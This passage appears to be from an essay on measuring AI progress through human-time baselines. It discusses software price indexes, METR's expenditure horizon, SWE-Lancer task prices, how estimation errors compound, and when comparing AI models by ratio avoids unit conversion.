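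The published estimates of how far software prices have fallen are correspondingly conservative. In *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a table of BEA data on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's online service, the index for custom software stays between 105 and 112 from 1985 to 2013 (2017 is 100). It fell about 20% between 1990 and 2024, from 110.1 to 88.6. The index for all software fell more, from 218.8 in early 1959 to 100 in 2017, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*.

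Using the custom index to convert person-hours would be circular, because a productivity factor derived from it mostly reflects BEA's own choices, such as the weight on packaged software and the size of the productivity adjustment. For example, if programmers' pay had risen by 3% a year from 1990 to 2024, it would have multiplied by 2.7. With prices down by 20%, the implied labour per unit of software would have fallen by a factor of about 3.4.

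The price of packaged software is also a poor guide to the hours spent writing it. A program that took 10,000 hours to write can sell for $1,000 to a thousand customers or $100 to ten thousand. The second price is 90% lower, but the effort and the revenue are the same. Price indexes can correct well for changes in what people buy and for differences in quality that market prices reflect, but they can't be used to work out how long a particular program would have taken to write.

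### Money instead of hours

Money has an advantage over hours because it can combine human labour with computing costs. METR uses this in its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI achieves more, and above it the person does.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. At $150 an hour, the estimated 16 hours of labour per one-percent speed-up cost roughly $2,500. According to The Decoder, six AI models each started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

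The result still depends on person-time, because converting to dollars moves the uncertainty into the cost of labour, where it is harder to see. If people need 32 hours per one-percent speed-up, the human cost doubles and every model that makes real progress looks better by comparison.

Hourly rates also vary by year and place. Wheeler's salary and overhead figures for Linux come to about $74 an hour in 2000. Converting his $1.07 billion total back at $150 an hour would give about 47,000 person-months, about half of the 95,469 he started with. AI spending is also hard to convert into person-time. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. That would pay for 16 hours of human work at $150 an hour, but it measures the cost of the AI's work, not how much human work it replaced.

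Market prices for whole tasks might avoid the need for an hourly rate. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains over 1,400 freelance software tasks from Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks and agents, describes two kinds of task. Engineering tasks, worth up to $32,000 each, require the model to fix a bug or build a feature and pass tests that experienced engineers checked three times. In management tasks, the model chooses between proposals, and the benchmark compares its choice with the original manager's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 26.2% of the engineering tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, which would have earned it about $403,000.

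Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate. If price tracked engineers' hours, and longer tasks were harder for AIs, models should have done better on the cheaper tasks. Kwa had expected price to be a decent proxy for hours, and says he still doesn't know why it wasn't.

Human time predicts success on METR's tasks, so the more likely problem seems to be that SWE-Lancer's prices are poor estimates of time. A client has to set a price before anyone knows how long the work will take, and may pay extra for urgency or rare skills. A $1,000 job could take a specialist four hours or a beginner twenty. But the prices could also be fairly accurate and the tasks unusual, with their difficulty for an AI depending on something other than length. Timing engineers on a sample of SWE-Lancer tasks would show which explanation is right, but until then price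 is a weak substitute for person-time.

### Combining the errors

A normalised figure usually contains several guesses multiplied together, so its errors multiply too. If the errors are independent, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle on a logarithmic scale, which statisticians call adding in quadrature:

$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + (\ln f_3)^2}$$

Suppose an estimator puts a job at 1,000 hours. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of 5 for the worker's familiarity with the code, 2.5 for the effect of the tools, and 3 for the human time itself, all as 80% ranges. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 8.6, which gives an 80% range of about 120 to 8,600 hours. If they all go the same way, the factor is 5 × 2.5 × 3, or 37.5.

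| Assumption | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Errors independent | 8.6 |
| Each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 | 20 |
| All errors go the same way | 37.5 |
| Independent, with the tools fixed | 7.0 |
| Independent, with the worker's familiarity fixed | 4.2 |

As the last two rows show, removing all the uncertainty about tools barely reduces the combined factor, because the largest factor dominates the total. Specifying how well the worker knows the code halves the combined factor and often takes only a sentence.

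The errors are probably correlated, because an estimator who pictures a slow, inexperienced worker may also picture one who knows nothing about the code and uses the tools badly. The 8.6 is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a safe working figure. The 37.5 is a worst case, and would be unusual unless one mistaken assumption affected every step.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of independent errors in task lengths but doesn't always remove it. If METR lists some tasks as much shorter than they are, AIs will fail tasks that look easy, and the fitted success curve will be too flat. METR expects errors in task lengths to lower 80% horizons, even though they inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest AIs. By one very rough estimate, correcting for these errors would raise the 80% horizons by about 20%.

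### When to avoid converting

For short tasks, it's often easier to time people again than to convert old times. Suppose a company wants to know how METR's four-hour tasks compare with current work by contractors who use AI. Three successful attempts at each of ten tasks would take 120 hours at the old speed, or about 240 if half of the attempts failed and took as long. At $150 an hour, that would cost at most $36,000, and less if the AI helps. Converting the 2025 times would require guessing how much the AI helps on each task, and the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. If the company recruits more widely, new baselines can also address another of Witkin's objections, that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people.

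Collecting new human completion times is impractical for tasks that last months, and impossible for people with 1990s habits and tools. Running the same AIs on two benchmarks, or keeping some of the same tasks in both, is a better way to connect them. METR did both when it enlarged its suite in January 2026. Some models' estimated time horizons fell by more than half and others rose by more than half, so a conversion factor taken from one model would have been badly wrong for another.

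Task overlap also makes two results look more consistent than they are. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reports a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days on the new task suite, compared with 109 on the old one. METR notes that the new figure is within the old confidence interval, but that interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. The difference is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the interval suggests.

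Anyone who mainly wants to know how fast AI is improving can often skip the conversion and use ratios between models, because an error shared by all the human times cancels out. This fits ErnestScribbler's finding that METR's doubling time is more robust than its time horizons. Kwa adds that AIs tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between them have somewhat smaller margins of error than the horizons themselves. But he sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

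Ratios can mislead too. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on METR's old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Even a large ratio represents little progress in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. They recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Readers can then check whether a ratio falls in a range where tasks that take humans longer are also harder for an AI.
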